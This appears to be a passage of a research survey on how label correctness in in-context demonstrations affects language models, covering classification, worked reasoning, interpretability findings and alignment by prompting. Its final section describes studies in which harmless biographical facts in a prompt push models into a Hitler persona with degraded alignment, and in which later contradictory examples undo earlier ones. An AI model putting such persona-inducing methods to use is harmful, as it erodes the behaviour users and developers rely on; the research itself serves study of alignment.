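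*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) found that choosing similar demonstrations made a large difference. The study tested 15 models from the GPT and OPT families with 16 demonstrations per prompt. On average across the classification tasks, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights did better with similar demonstrations than GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, did with random ones.

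This method would work on unlabelled text if correct labels were unnecessary. Margatina and colleagues tested this by giving the similar demonstrations random labels, and performance dropped significantly on almost all the datasets. One exception was RTE, on which many older models already had low accuracy. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that random labels did much more harm when demonstrations closely resembled the test input.

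The annotation audit suggests that real models do something close to voting. It compared Mistral with a rule that outputs the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model for the final decision. On the test data, this rule achieved 75% of the improvement that Mistral got from demonstrations for manifesto sentences and 93% for violence reports. The vote did at least as well as the language models when all the retrieved examples shared a label, but the models did better when the labels differed.

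Much of the benefit disappeared when the examples were chosen at random. Mistral's weighted F1 on manifesto sentences was 40.4 with definitions alone, 55.1 with similar examples added and 39.6 with random ones. Someone who tested only random examples might have concluded that examples, and therefore their labels, contribute nothing to this task.

In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with eight demonstrations. Choosing similar demonstrations instead of random ones raised accuracy from 74.0% to 92.5% on SUBJ (subjective versus objective sentences), but only from 95.2% to 96.1% on SST-2. Although the demonstrations contributed much more on SUBJ, reversing their labels affected most selection methods less there than on SST-2 and CR, another sentiment dataset. They suggest that a reversed sentiment label contradicts the text more directly than a reversed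 SUBJ label does.

What this result implies about the prior depends on how the answers were scored. If they were scored against the true labels, it would mean that reversed labels misled the model less on SUBJ, the less familiar task, which is the opposite of what the ordering predicts. If they were scored against the reversed labels, it would mean that the model adopted the new rule more easily on SUBJ, as expected if its prior there is weak.

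### The label on a single example

With only one demonstration, choosing the example also means choosing which label the model sees. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested this on three datasets in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. The study used five instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights and ten draws of examples, always with correct labels.

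An example labelled as entailment gave the best result in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, though not all of these differences were significant. For Gemma 2 on MNLI, which has three labels, the reported statistics are the most extreme possible with ten draws, so the entailment example must have beaten each alternative in every draw. Only Mistral 7B showed no significant differences on any dataset.

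Dikaios and colleagues suspect that entailment examples are more informative. The example may instead correct a bias in how often the model uses each label. Without demonstrations, Phi-4-mini would have had to change 36% of its answers on SciTail, a dataset of science questions, for its label frequencies to match the true ones. That figure fell to 18% after an entailment example and to 31% after a neutral one. But Gemma 2 had almost no such bias on MNLI without demonstrations (1.4%), so the example had almost nothing to correct.

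The experiment shows that two correct prompts can produce different results because of the labels they contain, though it doesn't test whether correct labels are necessary. Prompts with identical labels also produced different results in Liu's experiments. Researchers who use very few demonstrations could easily mistake such differences for an effect of label correctness.

### When the answer is a transcript

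All these tasks have a fixed list of answers. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) included one that doesn't. They studied models that accept sound as well as text, and removed all instructions from the prompts, leaving only recordings and their answers. They then gave each recording the answer to another, which breaks the correct pairing but preserves the label space and the format.

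The two models in this test, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, kept answering in the right format. Shuffling made transcription noticeably worse but made little difference to recognising a speaker's emotion from four options. For recognising the speaker's gender, it harmed only Qwen2.5-Omni, and only with larger numbers of demonstrations.

Piao and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of possible answers. A few emotion words make the task clear even when they follow the wrong recordings, but a transcript does so only when it matches its recording. Someone who heard a recording and then read an unrelated sentence would not guess that the task was transcription.

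A model can therefore need correct pairing just to recognize the task. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels, which assumes that a model can identify the task without the pairing. That assumption is reasonable for sentiment, where the labels "positive" and "negative" indicate the task, but not for transcription.

The researchers conclude more generally that these models use demonstrations mainly for the label space and format. The evidence for this is limited, because even correct demonstrations didn't improve the models' performance on the underlying tasks in the main experiments. If correct pairs don't help a model recognise emotions, shuffling them can't remove much benefit.

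### Wrong steps in worked reasoning

Demonstrations for mathematics and logic often include a chain of thought, meaning the steps that lead to the answer. The "label" then has two parts, the steps and the final answer, and experimenters can make either or both wrong.

Early results resembled those of Min and colleagues. In 2022, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh questioned whether models learn how to solve a problem from the steps they are shown. The same year, Wang, Min and colleagues found that demonstrations with invalid steps kept most of the benefit of valid ones, and that it mattered more whether the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order.

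Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, repeated this kind of test on models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with up to 40 demonstrations. The three tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), questions about dates, and Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people turns it over or leaves it alone. In one condition they replaced the final answer but kept the reasoning, and in the other they kept the answer but corrupted the reasoning, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or moving dates by 30 days.

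With four or five demonstrations, neither wrong answers nor wrong steps made much difference, in line with the earlier studies. With 40, each roughly halved accuracy on the mathematics and date questions. On Coin Flip, wrong answers caused the sharpest fall of all, while wrong steps had little effect.

The two kinds of wrong answer explain part of this pattern. On Coin Flip, the researchers swapped "yes" and "no" throughout, which gave the model a consistent new rule to learn, and even an 8-billion-parameter model began to reverse its answers. On the other tasks, they used random wrong numbers and dates, which follow no rule. As with classification, the number of demonstrations and the kind of error both affect the result, so the early finding that wrong answers do little harm doesn't extend to long prompts.

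### Whether strong models use worked examples

Wrong steps in demonstrations can't harm a model that ignores the demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that strong models largely ignore them in mathematics. They tested several families of instruction-trained models, including Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion weights, on GSM8K and the harder MATH set.

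Much of the apparent benefit of demonstrations on GSM8K came from teaching the model where to write its answer. The standard scoring script took the last number in a response as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put their answer in a marked box elsewhere. When the researchers changed the script to read the box, zero-shot prompts did as well as or better than prompts with demonstrations in most cases.

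They then damaged the demonstrations by replacing half or all of the text with "XXX", or by shuffling the words. In most settings, this didn't significantly lower accuracy. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, did benefit from worked examples, presumably because they were less able to produce the intermediate steps themselves.

This conflicts with Yang and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A model can imitate a wrong calculation because it looks like a method, but a row of "XXX" gives it nothing to imitate. Qiu and colleagues found a similar contrast in sentiment classification, where irrelevant demonstrations did much less harm than misleading ones. Cheng and colleagues also used at most eight demonstrations in the noise test, and Yang and colleagues found serious damage only in longer prompts.

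Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that "ignore" is too strong, at least for models of moderate size. They compared short worked examples with long ones written by reasoning models. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 26.8% to 45.7% with one set of long examples. The instruction-trained version rose from 77.0% to 82.5% with the same set, but fell to 62.0% with another. The scores would not have changed so much if the models had ignored their demonstrations, although some of the differences may come from the length or format of the answers.

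Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length, can also imitate examples too closely. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case where the demonstration and the test question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration solved its problem correctly by splitting the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The model did the same with the test question, which was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different approach. The resemblance made the model more likely to copy, as with similar examples in classification.

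*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), however, reports that demonstrations improve reasoning models' performance and reduce overthinking. Part of the reason it disagrees with Cheng and colleagues may be that a model that already knows how to solve a problem can still learn from an example when to stop reasoning.

Researchers have also trained models on wrong solutions, which, unlike prompting, changes the weights. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains many correct steps that a model can still learn from. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), deleting, inserting or reordering steps in the training solutions did far more damage than changing the content within steps. That resembles the 2022 finding about the order of steps in prompts. But the training set had over 4,600 solutions, so regularities in some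 could outweigh errors in others. A prompt with eight demonstrations gives much less opportunity for that, and a model's tolerance of errors in training is not evidence of how errors in a prompt will affect it.

### Which features predict that labels will matter

The best-tested feature is similarity between the demonstrations and the test input. Margatina et al. and Lyu et al. both randomised the labels of similar examples and found large drops in performance. Voting is a plausible mechanism, and the annotation audit supports it. However, almost all the evidence comes from classification, and for worked reasoning there are only examples of copying.

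There is also experimental evidence that two factors less related to the task's subject affect how much labels matter. Yoo and colleagues showed that labels can have little effect on accuracy when the model performs close to chance even with correct demonstrations. Labels also usually matter less when something else in the prompt identifies the categories. In the audit, label names and definitions reduced the effect of swapped labels on every dataset, though only slightly on violence reports.

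The strength of a model's prior is an uncertain predictor of how much correct labels matter. It works when the model has no prior, because correct labels are then the only source of information. Between that extreme and familiar tasks, the ordering is largely conjecture, because no study described here measures a model's prior on a wide range of tasks and then changes the labels of each in the same way. Zero-shot accuracy, the obvious measure of the prior, doesn't always predict the effect of labels. Without demonstrations, GPT-J did much better on SST-2 than on TREC, yet random labels reduced its accuracy more on SST-2. A low zero-shot score can mean either that the model hasn't learned the task or that it failed to identify the task from the prompt.

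It is plausible that labels matter more when answers are open-ended, but there has been little testing of this. Transcription differs from emotion recognition in many ways besides the number of possible answers, and Piao and colleagues compared them in only two models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers did the most harm on the task with just two options, but that was also the only task where the wrong answers followed a consistent rule. To isolate the effect of the answer format, researchers could give a model the same questions with and without a list of options and corrupt the same share of answers in both versions.

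## What happens inside a model that is shown false labels

When a model gives its usual answer despite wrong labels, the labels may have had no effect, or the model's prior may have outweighed their effect. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have looked at the calculations inside models. They have found components that copy false labels, and layers where the correct answer seems to be present before later layers replace it. These findings rule out some explanations, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure an "answer" inside a model.

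### Ways of looking inside

A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and every layer adds to that state. These additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and from MLPs, which work on one position at a time. After the last layer, an output step turns the state at the final position into a score (a logit) for every word, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

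The logit lens reads a prediction off an intermediate layer by applying the output step early:

scores at layer ℓ = W × norm(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, norm is a rescaling and W is the model's output matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes two weaknesses. The method assumes that intermediate states are already in the format that the output step expects, and it only shows a correlation. An answer that is readable halfway through may play no part in the final one.

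Causal tests change the internal values instead. Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another, for example from a run with gold labels into a run with false ones. If the model then gives the correct answer again, the copied values were enough to restore it.

### Where correct and false labels part

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used the logit lens on 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. It tested them on 14 classification datasets with up to 40 demonstrations, whose labels were correct, flipped, random or half flipped. Each label was equally likely to appear in the demonstrations, so label frequencies are unlikely to explain the results.

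With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate when the labels were flipped than when they were gold, and 15 points less accurate when they were random. On datasets with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the label that the flipped rule required, so it was partly following the false labels and not just making random errors.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with gold and flipped labels, but it diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers. In GPT-J, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with gold labels and fell with flipped ones. On all but one dataset, stopping at layer 16 therefore gave better answers with flipped labels than running the whole model. The researchers call this late drop in accuracy overthinking, and they found it in all 11 models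 and with random labels too.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Flipped, full model | Flipped, no late heads | Flipped, no late layers | Gold, full model | Gold, no late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
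| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers, while removing only the late MLPs hardly helped. This suggests the late heads bring in the false labels. But the effect was much weaker in the other two models. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers gained less than a point, although stopping earlier, at layer 27, helped on most datasets.

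Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the damage from false labels. Without the layers after layer 16, the gap between gold and flipped labels was still 16 points, compared with 28 for the full model.

The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. Halawi and colleagues counted a two-label prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median across the dataset. An intermediate layer can score well on this measure even if it favours "positive" for every review, as long as it does so more strongly for favourable reviews. Without this correction, early accuracy was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline. The early layers therefore contain information about the correct answer, but the label they favour isn't always correct.

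That information seems to come partly from the prior. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2 and gave incorrect demonstrations, stopping at an early layer no longer gave better accuracy than guessing. The early layers had no familiar relation to apply to the letters. Prompt wording also mattered. With false labels, accuracy rose and then fell for ten of 15 SST-2 layouts, but not for four others. The remaining layout gave poor results with any labels.

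### Heads that copy labels

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues measured where each head attends. Suppose the demonstrations label vegetables as "sport" and the test input is "beet". A head that copies the false rule should attend more to "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic" than to the labels after animals. Each head's score is its attention to the labels of inputs in the same class as the test input, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class.

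They took GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between gold and flipped labels across the 14 datasets, and 31.5% for random labels. Accuracy with gold labels fell by one or two points. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the heads on a separate toy task of sorting objects into animals, vegetables and sports, so the result isn't just due to choosing heads that suited the test datasets.

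These five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's on the toy task, whereas random sets of heads averaged almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. A false induction head similarly finds earlier inputs of the same class as the current one and copies their label, which is wrong.

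Copying the labels of similar inputs is also a good way to learn a new task, though the name suggests a fault. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies sums whose answers are all one too high and identifies related heads that also help with ciphers and with addition in base 8. According to the paper, removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

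Gao and Gao traced a similar process for arbitrary labels in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In the middle layers, about 20 heads record the class of each demonstration's sentence at the position of the label that follows. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare the class of the test sentence with these records and copy the labels of the demonstrations whose class matches. The process works for any consistent labelling, whether or not the labels are correct.

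One experiment made a label false without changing it, by replacing the sentence before it with one from the other class. With six demonstrations, this reduced the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 18, while substituting a different sentence of the same class changed almost nothing. Patching only the part of the label's state that records the class produced most of the same effect as replacing the sentence with one from the other class. These models therefore recorded the pairing of sentence and label and used it, although the effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where the odds fell by about a fifth.

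### Separate heads for recognising and learning a task

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, published in September 2025 by Haolin Yang, Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue, looks for different attention heads responsible for each. Its main results come from Llama 3 8B, with checks on five other models of up to 34 billion parameters. The prompts held eight demonstrations from seven classification datasets.

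The method uses the direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to each label word. Moving the internal state in the direction for "positive" makes that word more likely. Together, the directions for a task's labels define a small region, the task subspace. A head's recognition score is the size of the part of its output that lies in this subspace. Its learning score is how far that part points away from the wrong labels and towards the right one. For film reviews, recognition heads make the model answer with a sentiment word, and learning heads help it choose which one.

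The recognition heads sit deeper in the model and pay more attention to the labels in the demonstrations. The learning heads pay more attention to the test input. The researchers then removed the top 3% of each kind:

- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it.
- Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels.

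This helps explain why random labels can look harmless, because they still supply the label space that the recognition heads use. In another test, the researchers added the recognition heads' outputs from prompts with demonstrations to zero-shot prompts, which raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations. The model must then have chosen between the labels largely from its prior, as task location would predict.

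The learning heads are harder to interpret because the researchers identified them by how strongly they favour the correct label, which both the prior and gold demonstrations also favour. These heads attend mostly to the test input, so they might only be applying the prior. But when the researchers scrambled the letters in the demonstrations' texts, removing the learning heads barely mattered. Heads that only applied the prior to the test input should have been just as useful as before, so this result counts against that explanation.

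Recognition heads may also be less general than their name suggests. When the researchers replaced the labels with symbols such as "0" and "1", removing these heads had little effect, although the model still had to identify which answers were permitted. Other heads may do that job for unfamiliar labels. The study didn't test flipped labels in these experiments, so it doesn't show which heads have more influence on the answer when demonstrations contradict the prior.

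### Restoring an answer that identical labels removed

Liu tested more directly how false labels change an answer. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", Pythia-1B gave "dog" an average probability of 0.048 for descriptions of dogs, compared with 0.443 when the labels were balanced. Liu ran both prompts for each description and copied the attention output at the final position from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run in three of the model's 16 layers (7, 10 and 11). This raised the probability of "dog" to 0.431.

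The usual measure of success is

recovery = (patched − false) / (control − false),

where each term is the probability of the correct answer. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84 to 112%. This isn't something that any three layers would achieve. Across all 560 possible sets of three, average recovery was 18%, and only one set did better than this one. Patching just four of the model's 128 heads recovered 87.6%.

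Liu also zeroed the heads that pushed most directly towards "cat", including the one that had restored the most when patched. The probability of "dog" still stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Patching such heads is therefore enough to restore the answer, but the error can occur without their normal activity. Liu suggests that other heads compensate when these are missing.

The two tests can also disagree for a simpler reason. Removing a head takes away its push towards "cat", whereas patching also brings in whatever the head contributed in the balanced run, which may include a push towards "dog". Recovery could therefore be high partly because Liu had imported the right answer. A useful control would be to patch from a balanced run about a different dog. If recovery were just as high, the copied values would mostly be carrying the answer.

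*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls matter. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing a few heads damaged sums with clock times, and restoring the most important one repaired most of the damage. That head seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than the operation itself. Copying its values from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but values from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.34. Without the second measurement, the first would have looked like a transfer of addition.

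### Was the correct answer there all along?

Liu also applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the model ranked "dog" above "cat" for almost all descriptions of dogs, even when every demonstration said "cat". By layer 14, it did so for none of them. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

Two details make this less certain. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49%, so the later layers lost many correct answers even without misleading labels. The test also covers only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every description would score 100%. Checking descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether this happened. The patching results don't depend on the logit lens, but they only show which layers can restore the answer, not whether an earlier layer had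 already computed it.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian calculation can have intermediate steps. In the earlier worked example, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the usual mapping, and the labels then reverse them. A program that applied the evidence in this order would also favour the usual answer partway through. The Bayesian account describes how the final answer should depend on the prompt, so the order in which layers handle the evidence can't refute it.

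A model with no prior for a task may have no early answer to override. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights could work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. One demonstration used the wrong operation and the rest used the right one. The false demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across this task and one with invented words. When it made Qwen3-4B change a correct arithmetic answer to a wrong one, 81% of the wrong answers used its operation.

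Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could detect both operations in the early and middle layers. With the logit lens, neither had a noticeable probability until the late layers, where both appeared together. Removing five to ten of the attention heads most affected by the false demonstration improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. So a false label can compete with the correct rule throughout the later layers, without replacing an answer the model had already completed.

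### What unchanged accuracy can hide

If the prior and the demonstrations favour different answers, the final answer shows only which had the stronger effect. Suppose the meaning of the label words contributes 2.5 to Gao and Gao's margin and the demonstrations contribute 2.0 (these numbers are invented). Flipping the labels then lowers the margin in favour of the usual answer from 4.5 to 0.5, but the answer stays the same.

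The two parts also seem to pass through partly different components of the model. Removing the MLPs outside the label-copying circuit lowered the margin by 3.8 when the labels were meaningful words, but by only 1.1 when they were symbols.

Log likelihood would reveal the drop from 4.5 to 0.5, but some opposing effects cancel out and don't show even in the output probabilities. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the labels in demonstrations, in three Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. One group of heads supported the correct answer and another suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one set of numerical rules, removing the supporting group lowered the margin by 0.25 and removing the suppressing group raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so someone who tested all these heads together would have concluded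 that they didn't matter.

Conversely, a label's influence on internal states doesn't prove that it affected the answer. Jiao and colleagues' classifiers show that information about the false rule was present, but only their ablations test whether the model used it.

Different methods also select different components. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds little overlap between induction heads and the heads that carry a summary of the task, and its ablations suggest that the task-summary heads matter more for in-context learning. *When Context Misleads* (2026) links the effect of misleading demonstrations in Qwen3-4B to MLP neurons in the last few layers, whereas removing the late MLPs hardly helped GPT-J. These results may differ because the models differ, or only because the researchers looked in different places.

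Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers to simple tasks, and the largest model in the false-label experiments is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights. None of these studies looked inside text-davinci-002 or DeepSeek-R1, which reversed their answers most completely when the labels were flipped, so it is unclear whether the usual answer still appears in the middle layers of such models.

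## Alignment claims that depend on how models use demonstrations

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend. Developers normally do this by further training, but demonstrations in the prompt also shape a model's behavior. If demonstrations mainly bring out what the model already knows, it seems to follow that a few examples could be enough to align it, bad examples should do little harm, and unreliable labels should be good enough to draw out its knowledge.

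### A few examples of good conduct

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to align models trained only on ordinary language modelling. They cited Min and colleagues' results as a reason to focus on the style of the examples. Their prompt contains general instructions and three questions with carefully written answers. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer contains comfort, constructive advice and a warning.

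OpenAI models graded answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. With this prompt, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version, and Llama-2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. The weaker Llama-2 7B scored lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47).

Lin and colleagues give an explanation that resembles task location. When they compared Llama-2 7B with its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens that the chat model wrote were also the ones the untuned model ranked first at that point. The two models differed mostly in stylistic words, warnings and refusals. On this view, the untuned model already has the knowledge and only needs to be shown how an assistant writes.

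The demonstrations may not account for all of the improvement in safety. Llama-2 70B's safety score was 1.50 with a bare template and 4.88 with the general instructions and a single demonstration about renewable energy. That demonstration contains no refusal that the model could imitate, so much of the increase probably came from the written instructions.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The prompt usually did worse than instruction tuning, often by a wide margin. Llama-3 70B averaged 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after tuning. Much of the gap came from the second turn, which the prompt's examples didn't illustrate. Adding more single-turn examples stopped improving first-turn scores after 10 to 30 examples,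 and it lowered second-turn scores.

They also tested whether each answer has to match its question. The table gives first-turn scores for two untuned models, with three demonstrations and with six.

| Demonstrations | Mistral 7B, three | Llama 3.1 8B, three | Mistral 7B, six | Llama 3.1 8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
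| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three demonstrations, the answers alone worked almost as well as correctly paired questions and answers. But moving the answers to the wrong questions, the equivalent of shuffling labels, was worse than giving no demonstrations. Shuffled sentiment labels still show the model which answers it may give, whereas a mismatched reply shows an assistant ignoring the question. The advantage of correct pairs was larger with six demonstrations, partly because the researchers had picked the extra three for their effect on the MT-Bench score.

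The classification results therefore carry over only partly. A few examples can evoke an assistant's style, but pairing prompts with the wrong answers does more harm when the answers are open-ended than in classification. MT-Bench measures how well models follow instructions, so its scores don't show whether examples can make a model safe.

### When later examples contradict earlier ones

A developer's examples come at the start of a conversation, and a user can later add text that contradicts them. Kossen and colleagues tested a simple version of this by changing the label rule partway through the prompt. In one condition, N demonstrations with normal labels came before N with flipped labels. A second condition reversed the order, and a third alternated the two kinds. After 2N demonstrations, the model had seen N of each kind in every condition.

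Order affected the predictions, which differed significantly across the three conditions in almost every combination of model and task. The models began adjusting to the new rule immediately after the change, and at 2N they favoured whichever rule was more recent.

This effect could be strong. Suppose each demonstration counts for 90% as much as the one after it. Eight normal labels followed by eight flipped ones then favor the flipped rule by the equivalent of 3.2 demonstrations. If each flipped label again multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by 9, those odds rise about 1,200-fold, enough to overturn a prior of 99 to 1 against it. If the flipped labels came first, the odds would fall by the same factor.

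Kossen and colleagues infer that alignment by prompting may not overcome preferences learned in training, and that later user input could easily undo it. The first concern matters only when the desired conduct goes against those preferences. The examples that Lin and colleagues used mostly ask for things an untuned model can already do, so results with flipped labels have little bearing on them. The second concern applies more widely. But the experiment behind it covered only cases where the model had learned flipped labels well, and none of the models had been trained on human feedback. Such training might teach a model to prioritize a developer's instructions over later text.

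Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested whether good examples could override a prior that they had created themselves. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless first-person facts about Hitler's life until it answered as Hitler. Then they filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as one saying that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. Another model graded the alignment of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had been trained for two passes through the facts, the examples recovered 68% of the loss in alignment score. After five passes, they recovered only 14%.

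They trained another version to adopt the persona only when a question carried a certain tag. Examples of assistant answers to tagged questions reduced the share of Hitler-like answers from 60% to zero, but with untagged examples the share was 72%. If each figure is based on 100 answers, as in their main experiments, the rise from 60 to 72% could be chance. Either way, the untagged examples didn't help, so examples of good behavior may have to resemble the situations in which a model misbehaves.

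### Harmless facts that change a model's conduct

The idea that bad examples do little harm is doubtful even for classification, where Halawi and colleagues found that false demonstrations were harmful. It also rests on a misreading of Min and colleagues' finding, because random labels leave the set of possible answers unchanged, whereas examples of bad conduct change the answers themselves.

Bad examples in a prompt could do harm even if models learn nothing new from them and only recognise familiar patterns. A model might recognise the examples as something a particular kind of person would write, and then answer other questions as that person would.

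Berczi and colleagues found this effect without any training. They put up to 32 of the facts about Hitler in the prompt, as questions and answers. For each number of facts, they asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, repeating each question 20 times. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100, and was lower still, at 20 to 30, with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, scoring 70 to 80 on the five unrelated questions.

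Each fact was an accurate answer for Hitler and none expressed a political or ethical opinion, so the damage came from what the answers had in common. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that the examples must point to a character the model knows well from training.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same kind of prompt for 15 historical personas and added two controls. One replaced the facts with neutral ones of the same length, and the other mixed facts from different personas. The mixed facts resemble random labels because each looks normal on its own, but together they fit no single person.

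They measured the effect with a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. When the prompt contained facts about one persona, the probe's scores fell less for false claims that the persona would have believed than for other false claims. Neither control reproduced this difference, so the effect depended on a coherent set of facts. The model's answers matched the persona, but its internal representation of truth changed little. The controls concern historical beliefs, so they can't show how much neutral facts would lower an alignment score.

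The effects of training on harmful examples don't reliably predict what the same examples would do in a prompt. Models trained on narrow data such as bad medical advice can misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this effect was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Personas induced by prompts showed no such trend. Berczi and colleagues argue instead that training and prompting act on the same underlying beliefs, but they trained models on biographical facts, not harmful advice.

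### Labels that nobody has checked

As models take on tasks that people can't reliably judge, correct labels become harder to get. Researchers therefore try to elicit what a model knows using labels the model makes itself. For this purpose, it matters whether correct labels give higher accuracy than flawed ones, which depends on the kind of flaw.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximisation. It starts with a small number of randomly labelled examples, typically eight, a choice for which they cite Min and colleagues. The model then labels further examples one at a time, using the others as demonstrations, and can revise earlier labels. The method searches for a set of labels with a high score

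U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I,

where I counts logical contradictions, such as calling each of two replies better than the other, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest.

Llama models trained on these labels were almost as accurate as models trained on gold ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking mathematical solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues tested whether label errors simply had little effect by making a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had random errors. These labels worked substantially worse as demonstrations than the model's own. So the share of correct labels, on which label sensitivity is based, isn't enough to predict how well a set of labels will work.

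The method failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun. The model could not infer this preference, so its accuracy was no better than chance. As with the private Slack messages, only correct labels could have taught it the rule.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared random and gold labels on the same datasets. For choosing the better of two replies, one randomly labelled demonstration came within a point of the gold-label result. On the mathematical solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with gold ones. For guessing a blogger's gender, random labels were worse than no demonstrations. Using the model's own predictions as labels for the next round of prompts closed most of these gaps.

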